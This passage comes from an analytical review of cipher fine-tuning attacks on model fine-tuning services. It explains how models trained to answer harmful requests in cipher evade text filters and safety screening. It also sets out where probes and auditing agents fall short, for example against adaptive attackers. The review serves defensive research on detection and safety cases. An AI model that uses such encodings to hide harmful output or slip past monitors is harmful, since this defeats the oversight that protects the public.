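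The slips out of cipher also make ciphers hard to compare, since a cipher can seem to barely affect performance just because the agent seldom used it. A fair comparison would need agents that had practised each cipher equally and used it throughout the task. It would also need newer models, because Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026.

### Reasoning in another language

Guo, Sleight and Roger found that models reason badly in cipher, which may account for much of an agent's difficulty. Similarly, a model may understand a question in French but still reason better in English, because most of the reasoning it saw in training was in English.

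In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six reasoning models with public weights on 370 mathematics and science questions, each in English and ten other languages. They told the models which language to reason in, but the models often used English or Chinese instead. On competition mathematics, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reasoned in the requested language only 46.3% of the time. Stronger prompting raised this to 97.9%, but accuracy fell by a third, from 25.5% to 17.0%.

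The table gives accuracy with ordinary prompting, followed by accuracy with the stronger prompting, for four of the models.

| Model | Grade-school mathematics | Graduate-level science | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.5% → 48.9% | 25.5% → 19.2% | 17.4% → 8.3% |
| DeepSeek 32B | 70.2% → 71.7% | 40.3% → 33.4% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| Skywork 7B | 57.3% → 51.7% | 26.6% → 23.4% | 31.2% → 17.2% |
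| Skywork 32B | 75.4% → 71.9% | 53.6% → 39.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% |

The models lost little on easy problems and a third to a half of their accuracy on the hardest ones. The larger model in each family lost a smaller share on competition mathematics, though still a third. These figures probably understate the accuracy lost by changing language, because the models sometimes reasoned in the requested language even with ordinary prompting.

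Qi and colleagues then trained the DeepSeek 7B model on 100 worked mathematics solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The model reasoned in Thai or Telugu nearly every time it was supposed to, and in Japanese about 80% of the time. But its accuracy fell on all the tests, and training on 250 examples recovered very little of the loss. A short course of training can evidently keep a model reasoning in a language without teaching it to reason well in that language. The same could happen to an agent that an attacker trains to stay in cipher.

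Much more training removes most of the loss. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) trained two copies of an 8-billion-weight model for each of five languages, using the same questions and answers and about 500,000 examples per copy. One copy reasoned in the target language and the other in English. The first copy scored only 1.9 to 3.5 points lower on average. The gap was again widest on competition mathematics, at 5 to 7 points for four of the languages and 12 for Swahili, which has the least text online of the five.

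It's hard to say where a cipher would fall on this scale. A model has read some Swahili and almost nothing in a random letter cipher, but the enciphered text still has English words and grammar. The amount of training also differs greatly from the 100 examples Qi and colleagues used, so the two studies cover a wide range of training sizes.

Later work has not found an advantage in reasoning in a language other than English. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) trained a model to reason in Japanese, and at best it matched strong models that reasoned in English. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a case closer to the agent experiment, in which an agent searched German documents to answer German questions. The agent reasoned in English by default, and making it reason in German did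 not improve its results, even though everything it had to read was in German.

*Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) reports that even the best large models trained to reason in the user's language sometimes switch to another. If an agent working in cipher lapsed in the same way, each lapse would expose the attacker's work.

### Small errors over many steps

If small errors build up from step to step, as Zhu and colleagues suggest, agents should lose more than models answering single questions. A simple formula shows how large the effect could be:

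chance of finishing without a mistake = (chance of getting one step right)^(number of steps)

Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right in plain text and 97% in cipher. Over 50 steps, it would finish without a mistake about 61% of the time in plain text and 22% of the time in cipher.

| Steps | 99% per step | 97% per step | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 2% |
| 10 | 90% | 74% | 18% |
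| 50 | 61% | 22% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 5% | 87% |

The cipher would seem to barely affect the agent's performance on a test of single steps, but it would cut its successes by nearly two thirds on a 50-step task. The agent's chance of success falls below half at 69 steps in plain text and at 23 in cipher.

The error rates are invented, and the formula is an illustration rather than a measured mechanism. It assumes that every step is equally reliable, that a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at another, and that the model never corrects itself (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*). Real agents break all three assumptions, so their results can be better or worse than the formula predicts.

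### Why real agents depart from the formula

An experiment by Sinha and colleagues gives one reason to expect worse. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Most of the models got the first step right nearly every time. But even the best model answering without written reasoning made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

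To find out why, the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of a model's earlier answers. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the model made, and this happened with larger models too. Models trained to think before answering did not have this problem.

Thinking also let models do far more in one reply. Without any written reasoning, even very large models could not reliably add more than about six numbers from the list at once, while GPT-5 with thinking managed 2,176. Long tasks therefore seem to depend heavily on written reasoning, which models do badly in cipher. An agent that has to think in cipher might lose much of this benefit, and its garbled notes could lead it into further mistakes. No one in these studies tested models on long tasks while they reasoned in cipher.

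Other evidence suggests that the formula underestimates success on long tasks. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested agents on chains of dependent operations in software services, first separately and then together. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the separate segments on average, which predicts about 35% success on a chain of 20, but it succeeded on 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which did not check every earlier segment of a chain. The rest probably arises because failures cluster, so an agent that completes the start of a chain tends to complete the rest.

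Failure rates over time are harder to interpret. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Its success rate would then halve each time the task grew by a fixed amount. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

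That decline might only reflect which attempts are still running. Agents fail early on hard tasks, so the attempts still running later are mostly on easier ones. The overall failure rate can therefore fall even if the rate on each task stays constant. Data pooled from many tasks can't show whether the rate on each task is falling too. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors a "useful null model" and says that real runs tend either to go fine or to go badly wrong.

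Failed runs often go wrong early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a Claude model trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents catch their mistakes and go on to succeed. Still, it suggests that a cipher could hurt performance on long tasks by causing an agent to misread its encoded instructions at the start and spend the rest of the task on the wrong problem.

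Errors don't have to accumulate if something catches them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a task of more than a million steps by splitting it into tiny pieces and correcting errors along the way. The plan was known in advance, which is rarely true of open-ended research. A hidden agent would also have to check its work in cipher, with the same weakened reasoning that caused the errors.

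## Detecting cipher fine-tuning: probes and auditing agents

The ability a model keeps in cipher can also make the attack detectable. To answer an encoded question well, the model has to work out what the question means, and the company running the model can look for that meaning in its activations.

Some researchers have used probes to detect cipher fine-tuning. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text) instead of the text itself. In the main tests, a probe caught about 97% or more of harmful requests in ciphers it had not been trained on. Others have used auditing agents, language models that investigate a fine-tuning job before the customer can use the resulting model. An agent caught 56% of attacks of various kinds at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

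### Meaning inside the model

The clearest evidence that ability and detection go together comes from a test that changed only the model's ability. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, then attached it, unchanged, to copies of the model they had fine-tuned in five ciphers.

They scored the probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. The probe scored 99.90% on plain text. On enciphered text it scored only about 60% with the original model, which couldn't read the ciphers, and up to 98.85% with the models that had learned them. (The paper's introduction gives 98.85% as the highest score, while its abstract says "over 98.85%".)

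The probe did much better with the fine-tuned models than with the original, which suggests that it was detecting what the model understood. If it had only been reacting to strange-looking text, it should have done about as well with the original.

Youstra and colleagues found that the same small Llama scored no better than chance on school science questions written in cipher. The two teams trained their models separately, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a probe can detect a harmful request that the model understands too poorly to answer. This is plausible because recognising that a message is about weapons takes much less understanding than answering it correctly. If this holds more widely, an attacker could not evade a probe just by choosing a harder cipher, because the model would become useless before the probe stopped working.

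A probe can have an AUROC close to 100% and still miss many attacks. In one of He and colleagues' plain-text comparisons, an older type of probe had an AUROC of 97.40%, yet their new design raised the hit rate at 1% false alarms by 35.55%. Since no hit rate can exceed 100%, the older probe must have missed at least a quarter of the harmful conversations at that setting. He and colleagues report only AUROC for the cipher test, so it's unclear how many encoded requests their probe would catch at a low false-alarm rate.

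### How a linear probe works

A linear probe takes the thousands of activations for a token, multiplies each by a weight of its own, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

The h values are the model's activations, the w values and b are what the probe learns, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers train the probe on activations labelled harmful or harmless, adjusting the weights until the scores separate the two groups. The company then picks a threshold and blocks or reviews anything that scores above it.

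According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's internal states contain, and later adapted them into safety monitors. Probes add little compute because the model already computes the activations they read. The probe that He et al. built for Llama 3.1 8B has 262,000 weights, while the text classifier they fine-tuned from the same model added about 90 million.

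Each customer of a fine-tuning company has a different model, so a probe trained on one might fail on another. Youstra and colleagues therefore trained a single probe on activations from several fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 70B, some harmless and some attacked. They think this is the main reason it worked on new ciphers. The probe uses only the activations at the last input token, from one layer, though most of the middle layers worked about as well.

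### Probes and text monitors on the same attacks

Youstra and colleagues tested the probe on their Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR), which contains seven successful cipher attacks on Llama 3.1 70B. It also contains six harmless fine-tunes, for uses such as general conversation, questions about proteins and imitating a stronger model, and 57 small harmless ones, each on a single school or university subject. The harmless models are needed to measure false alarms, because a monitor that blocked everything would catch every attack.

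The researchers trained the probe on data from four of the cipher attacks and tested it on the other three, which used ciphers absent from the training data. They also kept the test requests separate from the training requests.

They compared the probe with three monitors that work on text: OpenAI's moderation filter, an Anthropic model from 2024 told to watch for coded messages, and the fine-tuned model itself, given similar instructions. The table gives each monitor's lowest and highest score across the models.

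| Monitor | Harmful requests in cipher caught | Accuracy on harmless fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation filter | 0% to 0.2% | 65.9% to 99.8% |
| Separate language model | 45.8% to 100% | 83.0% to 99.7% |
| Fine-tuned model judging itself | 87.4% to 99.9% | 86.0% to 99.9% |
| Probe, ciphers in its training data | 100% | 99.6% to 100% |
| Probe, new ciphers | 96.8% to 99.5% | 99.6% to 100% |

The paper's abstract claims a detection accuracy above 99%. Accuracy averages 99.4% over all seven attacks but 98.5% over the three new ciphers. The lowest score was on a cipher closely related to ones in the training data, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the misses.

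Both language-model monitors did very well on some ciphers and much worse on others, so a company that tested one of them on a single cipher could easily misjudge it. The probe's main advantage is that its worst result is much better than either monitor's worst.

The accuracy figures in the right-hand column combine false alarms with missed harm, because Youstra and colleagues asked the harmless models both ordinary questions and harmful ones in plain English. The probe made at most four mistakes per 1,000 on any of these models, so its false-alarm rate must have been low unless ordinary questions made up a small part of the test. Yet the paper describes the probe's false-positive rates as "low to moderate". The threshold may account for the difference, since the researchers tried several and the false-alarm rate depends on which one a company chooses.

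### Harm or just cipher?

Every encoded request in CIFR is harmful. Youstra and colleagues did not define or test harmless use of an attacked model, so a probe could score very well by detecting cipher and ignoring harm. A language model told to treat coded messages as suspicious could do the same.

In one of their results, a probe trained only on plain English did poorly on new ciphers, but adding a single family of ciphers to its training data improved it dramatically. This fits the worry that the probe learned to classify coded text as bad.

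Other evidence suggests that the probe does detect harm. The researchers added the probe's direction (the pattern of activations it looks for) to Llama's activations as the model answered questions in English. In their examples, this changed the reply to a harmful request but made no meaningful difference to a harmless one. The probe from He and colleagues also did badly on enciphered text until the model could read it, which would not have happened if it detected only the cipher. The CIFR probe probably responds to both harm and encoding, and testing it on harmless encoded requests would show how much it relies on each.

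Even a detector that only recognizes ciphers would be useful, since few honest customers need a model that writes in cipher. But some have data that resembles cipher text, such as a company's private notation, and none of these studies measured how often a probe would wrongly flag these customers.

Youstra and colleagues also found that the information a probe uses is spread widely through the model. They fitted a probe, removed the direction it had used from the activations and fitted another to what remained, repeating this 500 times. Detection stayed nearly perfect for about the first 100 directions and better than chance until around the 300th. They take this to mean that harmfulness occupies many directions and that any single probe may miss some of them. The redundancy could help a defender, since running many probes takes little compute. One would also expect this result if the probes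 were detecting something as conspicuous as a change of alphabet.

Probes raise another kind of false alarm when honest and dishonest customers discuss the same subject. He and colleagues report that their probe still did worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms, where harmless discussion can resemble malicious planning. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) examines whether probes can separate harmful assistance from legitimate analysis of the same material, and describes how lowering the threshold to catch more harmful requests can block more harmless ones. A biologist working on vaccines is therefore more likely to set off a false alarm than someone asking for recipes.

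Neither Youstra and colleagues nor He and colleagues tested their probes against attackers who knew about them and adapted, so the figures of 97% and above apply only to attackers who didn't try to fool the probe. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, because an attacker who fine-tunes a model has some influence over its activations. He and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models learned to evade activation monitors they had not encountered in training. It's unclear whether an attacker could train a model to do this through a fine-tuning API without seeing the activations, or how much more capability the model would lose.

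### Asking the fine-tuned model

A fine-tuned model that can decode the cipher can also check its own encoded answers for harm. Halawi and colleagues tested this in 2024 by asking the GPT-4 model they had fine-tuned whether its encoded replies to harmful requests were harmful. It flagged 99.2% of the replies, while the original GPT-4, which couldn't read the cipher, flagged 4.2%.

The 99.2% is weak evidence that the judge could tell harmful replies from harmless ones, because nearly all the replies were harmful and a judge that flagged everything would have done just as well. In a more demanding test, the researchers gave the same judge replies from the model before its harmful training, when it still refused most requests. The judge's verdicts on the encoded replies matched the original GPT-4's verdicts on the decoded versions 95% of the time. Flagging everything would have failed badly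 here, so the fine-tuned model acting as judge could distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones.

But Halawi and colleagues point out that this defence relies on a model that may be compromised. The attacker chose the model's training data and could use it to train the model to judge dishonestly as well as to comply with requests. CIFR's high scores for models judging themselves have the same weakness, since the attackers in those tests had trained the models only to answer.

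One way around this is to add a component that the attacker did not modify, then question the model. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights on hundreds of models that they had fine-tuned to have particular quirks. When they attached these weights to a new fine-tuned model, it tended to describe what it had learned.

Researchers tried the adapter on nine versions of Llama 3.3 70B that they had fine-tuned in cipher. A summarising program turned each model's answers into five guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The adapter succeeded in 26 of 45 runs (57.8%) and caught seven of the nine models at least once. The models' answers described a willingness to help with harmful requests but never mentioned a cipher. The adapter's training had included no encoded text, so it was detecting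 the result of the attack without having been trained on the method.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on 56 models with other hidden behaviours, which earlier researchers had trained the models not to confess. An investigating agent using the adapter identified 59% of the behaviours, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. This partly answers the objection about trust, though the cipher models had not been trained to conceal anything. Larger models also described themselves more accurately, which suggests that stronger models might be easier to question as well as better at using ciphers.

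The researchers report the 57.8% without a false-alarm rate for ordinary customers' fine-tunes. The adapter made five guesses per run, so it might also have flagged some harmless models.

A company can also use a model's knowledge of the cipher to examine the training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a search for a written instruction that would make a model likely to produce a given set of answers. The researchers took models that had learned a cipher from harmless examples and searched for an instruction that would make the encoded harmful answers likely. For every combination of cipher and model, at least one of four searches produced readable text that mentioned harmful activity, and the text often openly ordered it.

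When the researchers started with models that had not learned the cipher, the search gave bland instructions in all but one case. This matches what He and colleagues found with their probe, where the meaning became available only once the model could read the code. The method would let a company check the data before the harmful training, but the researchers did not try it on harmless encoded data, so its false-alarm rate is also unknown.

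### Auditing agents

A company that offers fine-tuning has the training data and the model from before and after training. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave all of this to a language model agent and had it look for signs of an attack. The agent reads training examples, puts the same questions to both models and compares their replies. With its full set of tools, it can also read a summary of the whole dataset, write programs and run a safety test of 330 harmful requests, adapted to whatever attack it suspects. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

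The agent must adapt its test to detect cipher attacks, because the attacked model behaves well in English. It works out the code from the training examples, then asks both the original and fine-tuned models a harmful question in that code. The original model can't interpret the question, but the fine-tuned one answers it, and the agent decodes the answer to confirm that it is harmful. In 2024, GPT-4 couldn't decode either of Halawi and colleagues' codes, even with 25 examples. By 2025, Claude Sonnet 4, the model the agent runs on, could learn a cipher from a few examples. Progress in language models therefore helps defenders too, since they can use a model that no attacker has trained.

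Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight attacks against OpenAI models. Two of the attacks used ciphers, and the others included hidden trigger phrases and a dataset in which only 1% of the examples were malicious. The team also fine-tuned five harmless models, including difficult cases such as one trained on Kashmiri, which has little text online. With each set of tools, the agent audited each of the 13 models 20 times, for 160 audits of attacked models and 100 of harmless ones.

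| What the agent could use | Attacks caught, no false alarms | Attacks caught, 1% false alarms | Attacks caught, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus the adapted safety test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus a summary of all the data | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools, including writing programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
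| Ten audits combined, with training data and both models | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

With all its tools, the agent caught an average of 56.2% of attacks across all eight kinds, at a 1% false-alarm rate. It detected both cipher attacks in at least some audits, but had more trouble with one of them. The 56.2% average is not specific to ciphers, and Egler and colleagues show the rate for each attack only in a chart.

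The figures for 1% false alarms are also less reliable, because with 100 audits of harmless models, 1% is a single audit. Allowing no false alarms would have cut the hit rate with all tools from 56.2% to 6.2%. The fourth row has a hit rate of only 4.2% at 1% false alarms, though the agent had more to work with than in the third row. A few overcautious audits could explain the difference. The hit rates at 5% false alarms are much steadier, at 58% to 60% for every set of tools that included the adapted safety test.

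One false alarm in 100 audits is consistent with a true rate between almost zero and about 5%. The true rate could be even higher, because the audits covered only five models and the researchers set the threshold using the same audits they scored.

Combining audits looks more promising. In the last row, an agent read ten earlier audits of the same model, investigated further and gave the final score. It caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. Drawing on ten audits seems to reduce the effect of one agent fixating on a misleading example.

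Detection rates also varied with the auditing model. Given the training data and both models, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, while Sonnet 4 caught 20.3%. Egler and colleagues could not use Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to work on explicit cipher content. They also tried to distract the agent with misleading training data. This failed, but they warn that a more skilled attacker might succeed. Newer models would presumably do better, although no one seems to have repeated the test with them.

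Later work on auditing has mostly looked at other threats. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its original to find subjects on which an attacker has planted biased content. It reports that the changes from harmless fine-tuning are hard to distinguish from the attacker's, which is also the auditing agent's main difficulty.

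### Ten attacks in ten thousand jobs

Because nearly all customers are honest, a false-alarm rate of 1% can still produce many more false alarms than detected attacks. Suppose a company receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and 10 of them are malicious. If the agent performs as it did in the test, it will catch five or six of the malicious jobs and wrongly flag about 100 of the 9,990 honest ones.

share of flagged jobs that are malicious = attacks caught ÷ (attacks caught + false alarms) = 5.6 ÷ (5.6 + 99.9) ≈ 5%

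So about 19 in 20 flagged customers would be innocent. If one job in 100 were malicious instead of one in 1,000, the malicious share of flagged jobs would rise to 36%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% with the same hit rate would have the same effect. But if the true false-alarm rate were 5%, which is consistent with the test results, the company would flag about 500 honest customers to catch six attackers.

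The agent is more useful for choosing which jobs to examine than for rejecting them automatically. It would narrow 10,000 jobs to about 105, few enough for people to review, and malicious jobs would be about 50 times more common in that group than in the original 10,000. An audit with access to the training data and both models cost about $1, while the average fine-tune in the study cost $120. Auditing all 10,000 jobs at that price would cost $10,000, though the full set of tools that achieved 56.2% costs more.

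Running the agent again on the flagged jobs would leave about one honest customer flagged, along with three attackers, if its mistakes were independent from one audit to the next. The number of honest customers still flagged would probably be higher, because the agent tends to have trouble with particular kinds of job. For instance, it gave the protein model high risk scores because it wrongly identified false medical information in the training data, and it could easily make the same mistake again.

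The same arithmetic applies to probes, except that they check individual requests. A probe that wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless requests would raise about four false alarms per 1,000 requests from an honest customer. But an attacker who kept sending harmful requests would set it off almost every time, so a company could look for accounts with many alarms and ignore the occasional one. That would work poorly against someone who needed an answer to only one harmful request.

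Some of the agent's alarms about harmless jobs were also partly justified. The Kashmiri model had stopped refusing some harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent. Egler and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training without the customer intending it, and that a strong enough auditor can get a harmless model to misbehave. A company that counts such cases as false alarms will underestimate its auditor, but one that blocks them all will turn away customers who have done nothing wrong.

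## What the cost means for companies that sell fine-tuning

How much a company needs probes and audits depends partly on which models its customers can fine-tune. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not appear to let the public fine-tune their strongest models, so an attacker has to start from an older or smaller one. The attack is then worthwhile only if that model, working in cipher, is still more capable than the best model the attacker could download and use in plain English.

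### Fine-tuning on sale in late 2026

OpenAI will soon end its fine-tuning service. The deadline for new training jobs is January 6, 2027, and on January 14 OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, including every version that customers have fine-tuned. These models are old. The GPT-4.1 family, which OpenAI's fine-tuning guide uses in its examples, dates from April 2025.

OpenAI gave no reason for the closure in its published timeline, so the closure isn't evidence that cipher attacks worried the company. Sawers (2026), writing for the software company Tessl, links the closure to newer models that need fine-tuning less. In 2025, OpenAI was still recommending fine-tuning to businesses as "the tailored option".

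Google is still expanding its fine-tuning service. On November 20, 2026, it made fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Flash is Google's faster and cheaper line. Ten days earlier, Google had released Gemini 4 Carbon, which it calls its frontier model for complex work, but its November announcements include no fine-tuning for any Gemini 4 model.

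Anthropic's offer is less clear. Its *Service Specific Terms* says the company "may offer" fine-tuning but names no model. An earlier announcement, *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, covered only the smallest Claude 3 model, sold through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic said then that its fine-tuning technique preserved the Claude 3 family's low risk of harmful outputs, and a cipher attack would be a hard test of that claim.

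OpenAI describes its screening in the most detail of the three companies. It tests finished models against a separate failure threshold for each category of harm and blocks any model that exceeds one. An attacker whose model misbehaves only in cipher can pass a test like this, so any protection after that has to come from something else.

### Lost capability as a safety argument

A company could cite the capability cost in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. The company would argue that even if an attacker gets through every check, the model's answers in cipher will be too poor to help anyone.

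Some of the evidence supports this. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B did no better than chance in cipher, and the agents that Zhu and colleagues told to work in code lost 40% of their score. The complex ciphers that often evaded Anthropic's filter lowered performance by about a third. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 77.6% in plain text on the five science tests in that study. Losing a third would lower that to about 52%, so an attacker would have done better using Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, which averaged 61.2% in plain text.

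The small models that fail in cipher are also the least able to help with anything dangerous, so the protection from lost capability is strongest for the models that pose the least risk. Fine-tuning can also remove most of the loss, and *Trojan-Speak* measured a drop of under 5%.

Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend that safety cases for frontier models not rely on jailbreaks meaningfully reducing a model's capability. They also say a company shouldn't discount the help a jailbroken model could give unless it has tested that combination of model, jailbreak and task. This advice applies at least as strongly to fine-tuning, because practice in a cipher reduces the loss of capability.

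Averages are a poor basis for a safety case because an attacker can choose which jailbreak to use. In the same study, an attack that used no cipher got 84% of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's filter on two of the three models tested, and those models lost 10% to 14% of their capability. A company that quoted the one-third loss from complex ciphers would be describing an attack that a sensible attacker would reject in favor of one that preserves more of the model's capability.

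Retrying weakens the argument further when the attacker can check the result. Suppose an agent completes a task 50% of the time in plain text and 30% of the time in cipher, a relative degradation of 40%. If the attacker makes five independent attempts and can recognise a success, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − chance of one success)^5

That gives about 97% in plain text and 83% in cipher, so the relative degradation falls to 14%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, and each one gives a monitor another chance to catch the attacker. Still, an attacker can easily check whether a program runs, while checking a laboratory procedure is slow and expensive, so lost accuracy should hinder an attacker more in biology than in software.

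### How Anthropic counts its protection

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that some jailbreaks substantially reduce a model's ability, but doesn't count this loss as a success of the company's filters. It calls the variation between jailbreaks "concerning" because attackers could probably find new methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

Anthropic relies instead on evidence from people trying to break the system. Testers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, or 0.005 per thousand attempts. None has found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many harmful questions. Capability loss may still affect these figures indirectly, if graders counted an attack as a success only when the answers were useful.

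These results would be hard to apply to fine-tuning. Anthropic argues that its internal probes are hard to fool because an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's internal representations. That argument is reasonable when the attacker can only write prompts, but a customer who trains the model also changes its representations.

### What the attacker could use instead

The same accuracy in cipher can be worthless or very valuable to an attacker, depending on what other models are available. Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it where no company sees the requests, so a cipher attack on a closed model has to produce a model that is better by enough to justify the risk of getting caught.

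Halawi and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 with Llama 2 70B, though their figures came from different versions of the test. Both open-weight and closed models have improved greatly since then, so the gap in capability between them is what matters now.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, he finds when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

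Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the lag grew by a day for each day without a better open-weight model. Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, but fine-tuning customers can't buy those.

Other measurements mostly give a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months for long tasks. The lag is longer for hacking, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. An older analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. If that difference persists, scores on public tests make open-weight models look closer than they are. A company worried about hacking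 should therefore assume a lead over open-weight models of more than Raschka's 93 days.

The lost capability can also be measured in months of progress. Zhu and colleagues observe that a jailbroken Claude model tends to score about as well as an unmodified one a tier or two below it. Opus 4.5 averaged 68.4% across the five tests under the jailbreaks, and Sonnet 4, released six months before it, averaged 67.9% in plain text. That is a loss of about six months of progress, more than the four-month lag of open-weight models, so an attacker would have done about as well, or better, by downloading an open-weight model.

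In the strongest setting, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking averaged 76.5% under the jailbreaks, close to the 77.6% that Opus 4.5 scored in plain text without extended thinking. The two models came out about ten weeks apart, so the capability loss was equivalent to about ten weeks of progress, less than most estimates of the open-weight lag. The comparison favors the jailbroken model, because an attacker could let an open-weight model think at length too. It is also rough because models differ in size as well as age, and the average includes jailbreaks without ciphers. But the loss and the lag are now close enough that a company can't assume the loss is larger.

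The age of the models on sale matters more than either figure. GPT-4.1 is about 20 months old, twice the longest lag in these estimates, so an attacker would probably gain nothing by fine-tuning it in cipher, even if the cipher didn't reduce its capability at all. Gemini 3.8 Flash is much newer, so Google would have to compare it directly with the best open-weight models on the tasks it worries about.

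### A worked example

The comparison reduces to one number, the loss at which the attacker would do equally well with either model:

break-even loss = 1 − (open-weight accuracy ÷ closed model's plain-text accuracy)

The open-weight accuracy should come from a model whose refusals have already been removed, because an attacker would use that version. If the relative degradation in cipher is greater than the break-even loss, the open-weight model is the better choice for the attacker. Index scores such as 337 and 368 can't be used here because they aren't percentages of questions answered correctly.

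Suppose a closed model gets 80% of a set of hard questions right and an open-weight model gets 70%. The break-even loss, at which the closed model does no better than the open-weight one, is 1 − 70 ÷ 80, or 12.5%. On long tasks, where both models do worse, the scores might be 50% and 40%, and the break-even loss would be 20%.

| Task | Closed model, plain text | Loss in cipher | Closed model, cipher | Open-weight model, plain text | Attacker's better choice |
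|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 80% | 5% | 76% | 70% | Closed model |
| Hard questions | 80% | 22% | 62% | 70% | Open-weight model |
| Long tasks | 50% | 15% | 42.5% | 40% | Closed model |
| Long tasks | 50% | 40% | 30% | 40% | Open-weight model |

The accuracies are invented, but three of the losses are close to measured ones: 5% for a thoroughly trained encoding, 22% for GPT-4 in 2024 and 40% for Claude agents. The 15% represents an agent with more practice in its cipher, whose loss nobody has measured.

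The encoded score drops more on long tasks, but the closed model may also have its biggest lead there. In the example, a 15% loss would make the attack pointless on hard questions but still worthwhile on long tasks. A company therefore can't assume that agent tasks are safe because the loss on them is large.

The break-even loss also changes with every model release. If a new open-weight model scored 77% on the hard questions, the break-even loss would fall below 4%, and even the well-trained cipher would no longer be worth using. If the company instead began selling fine-tuning for a model that scored 90%, the break-even loss against the old open-weight model would rise to 22%.

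The calculation measures only the harm that the fine-tuning service adds. An attacker could still do harm with an open-weight model that outperforms the fine-tuned one. Some developers may leave dangerous material out of an open-weight model's training data, and the model's general scores would then overstate how much it could help an attacker.

### What each restriction costs honest customers

Halawi and colleagues suggested that companies put practical limits on fine-tuning for models far more capable than open-weight models, for instance by offering it only to trusted partners and monitoring what they do. Under this policy, an older model that open-weight models have overtaken would need fewer restrictions.

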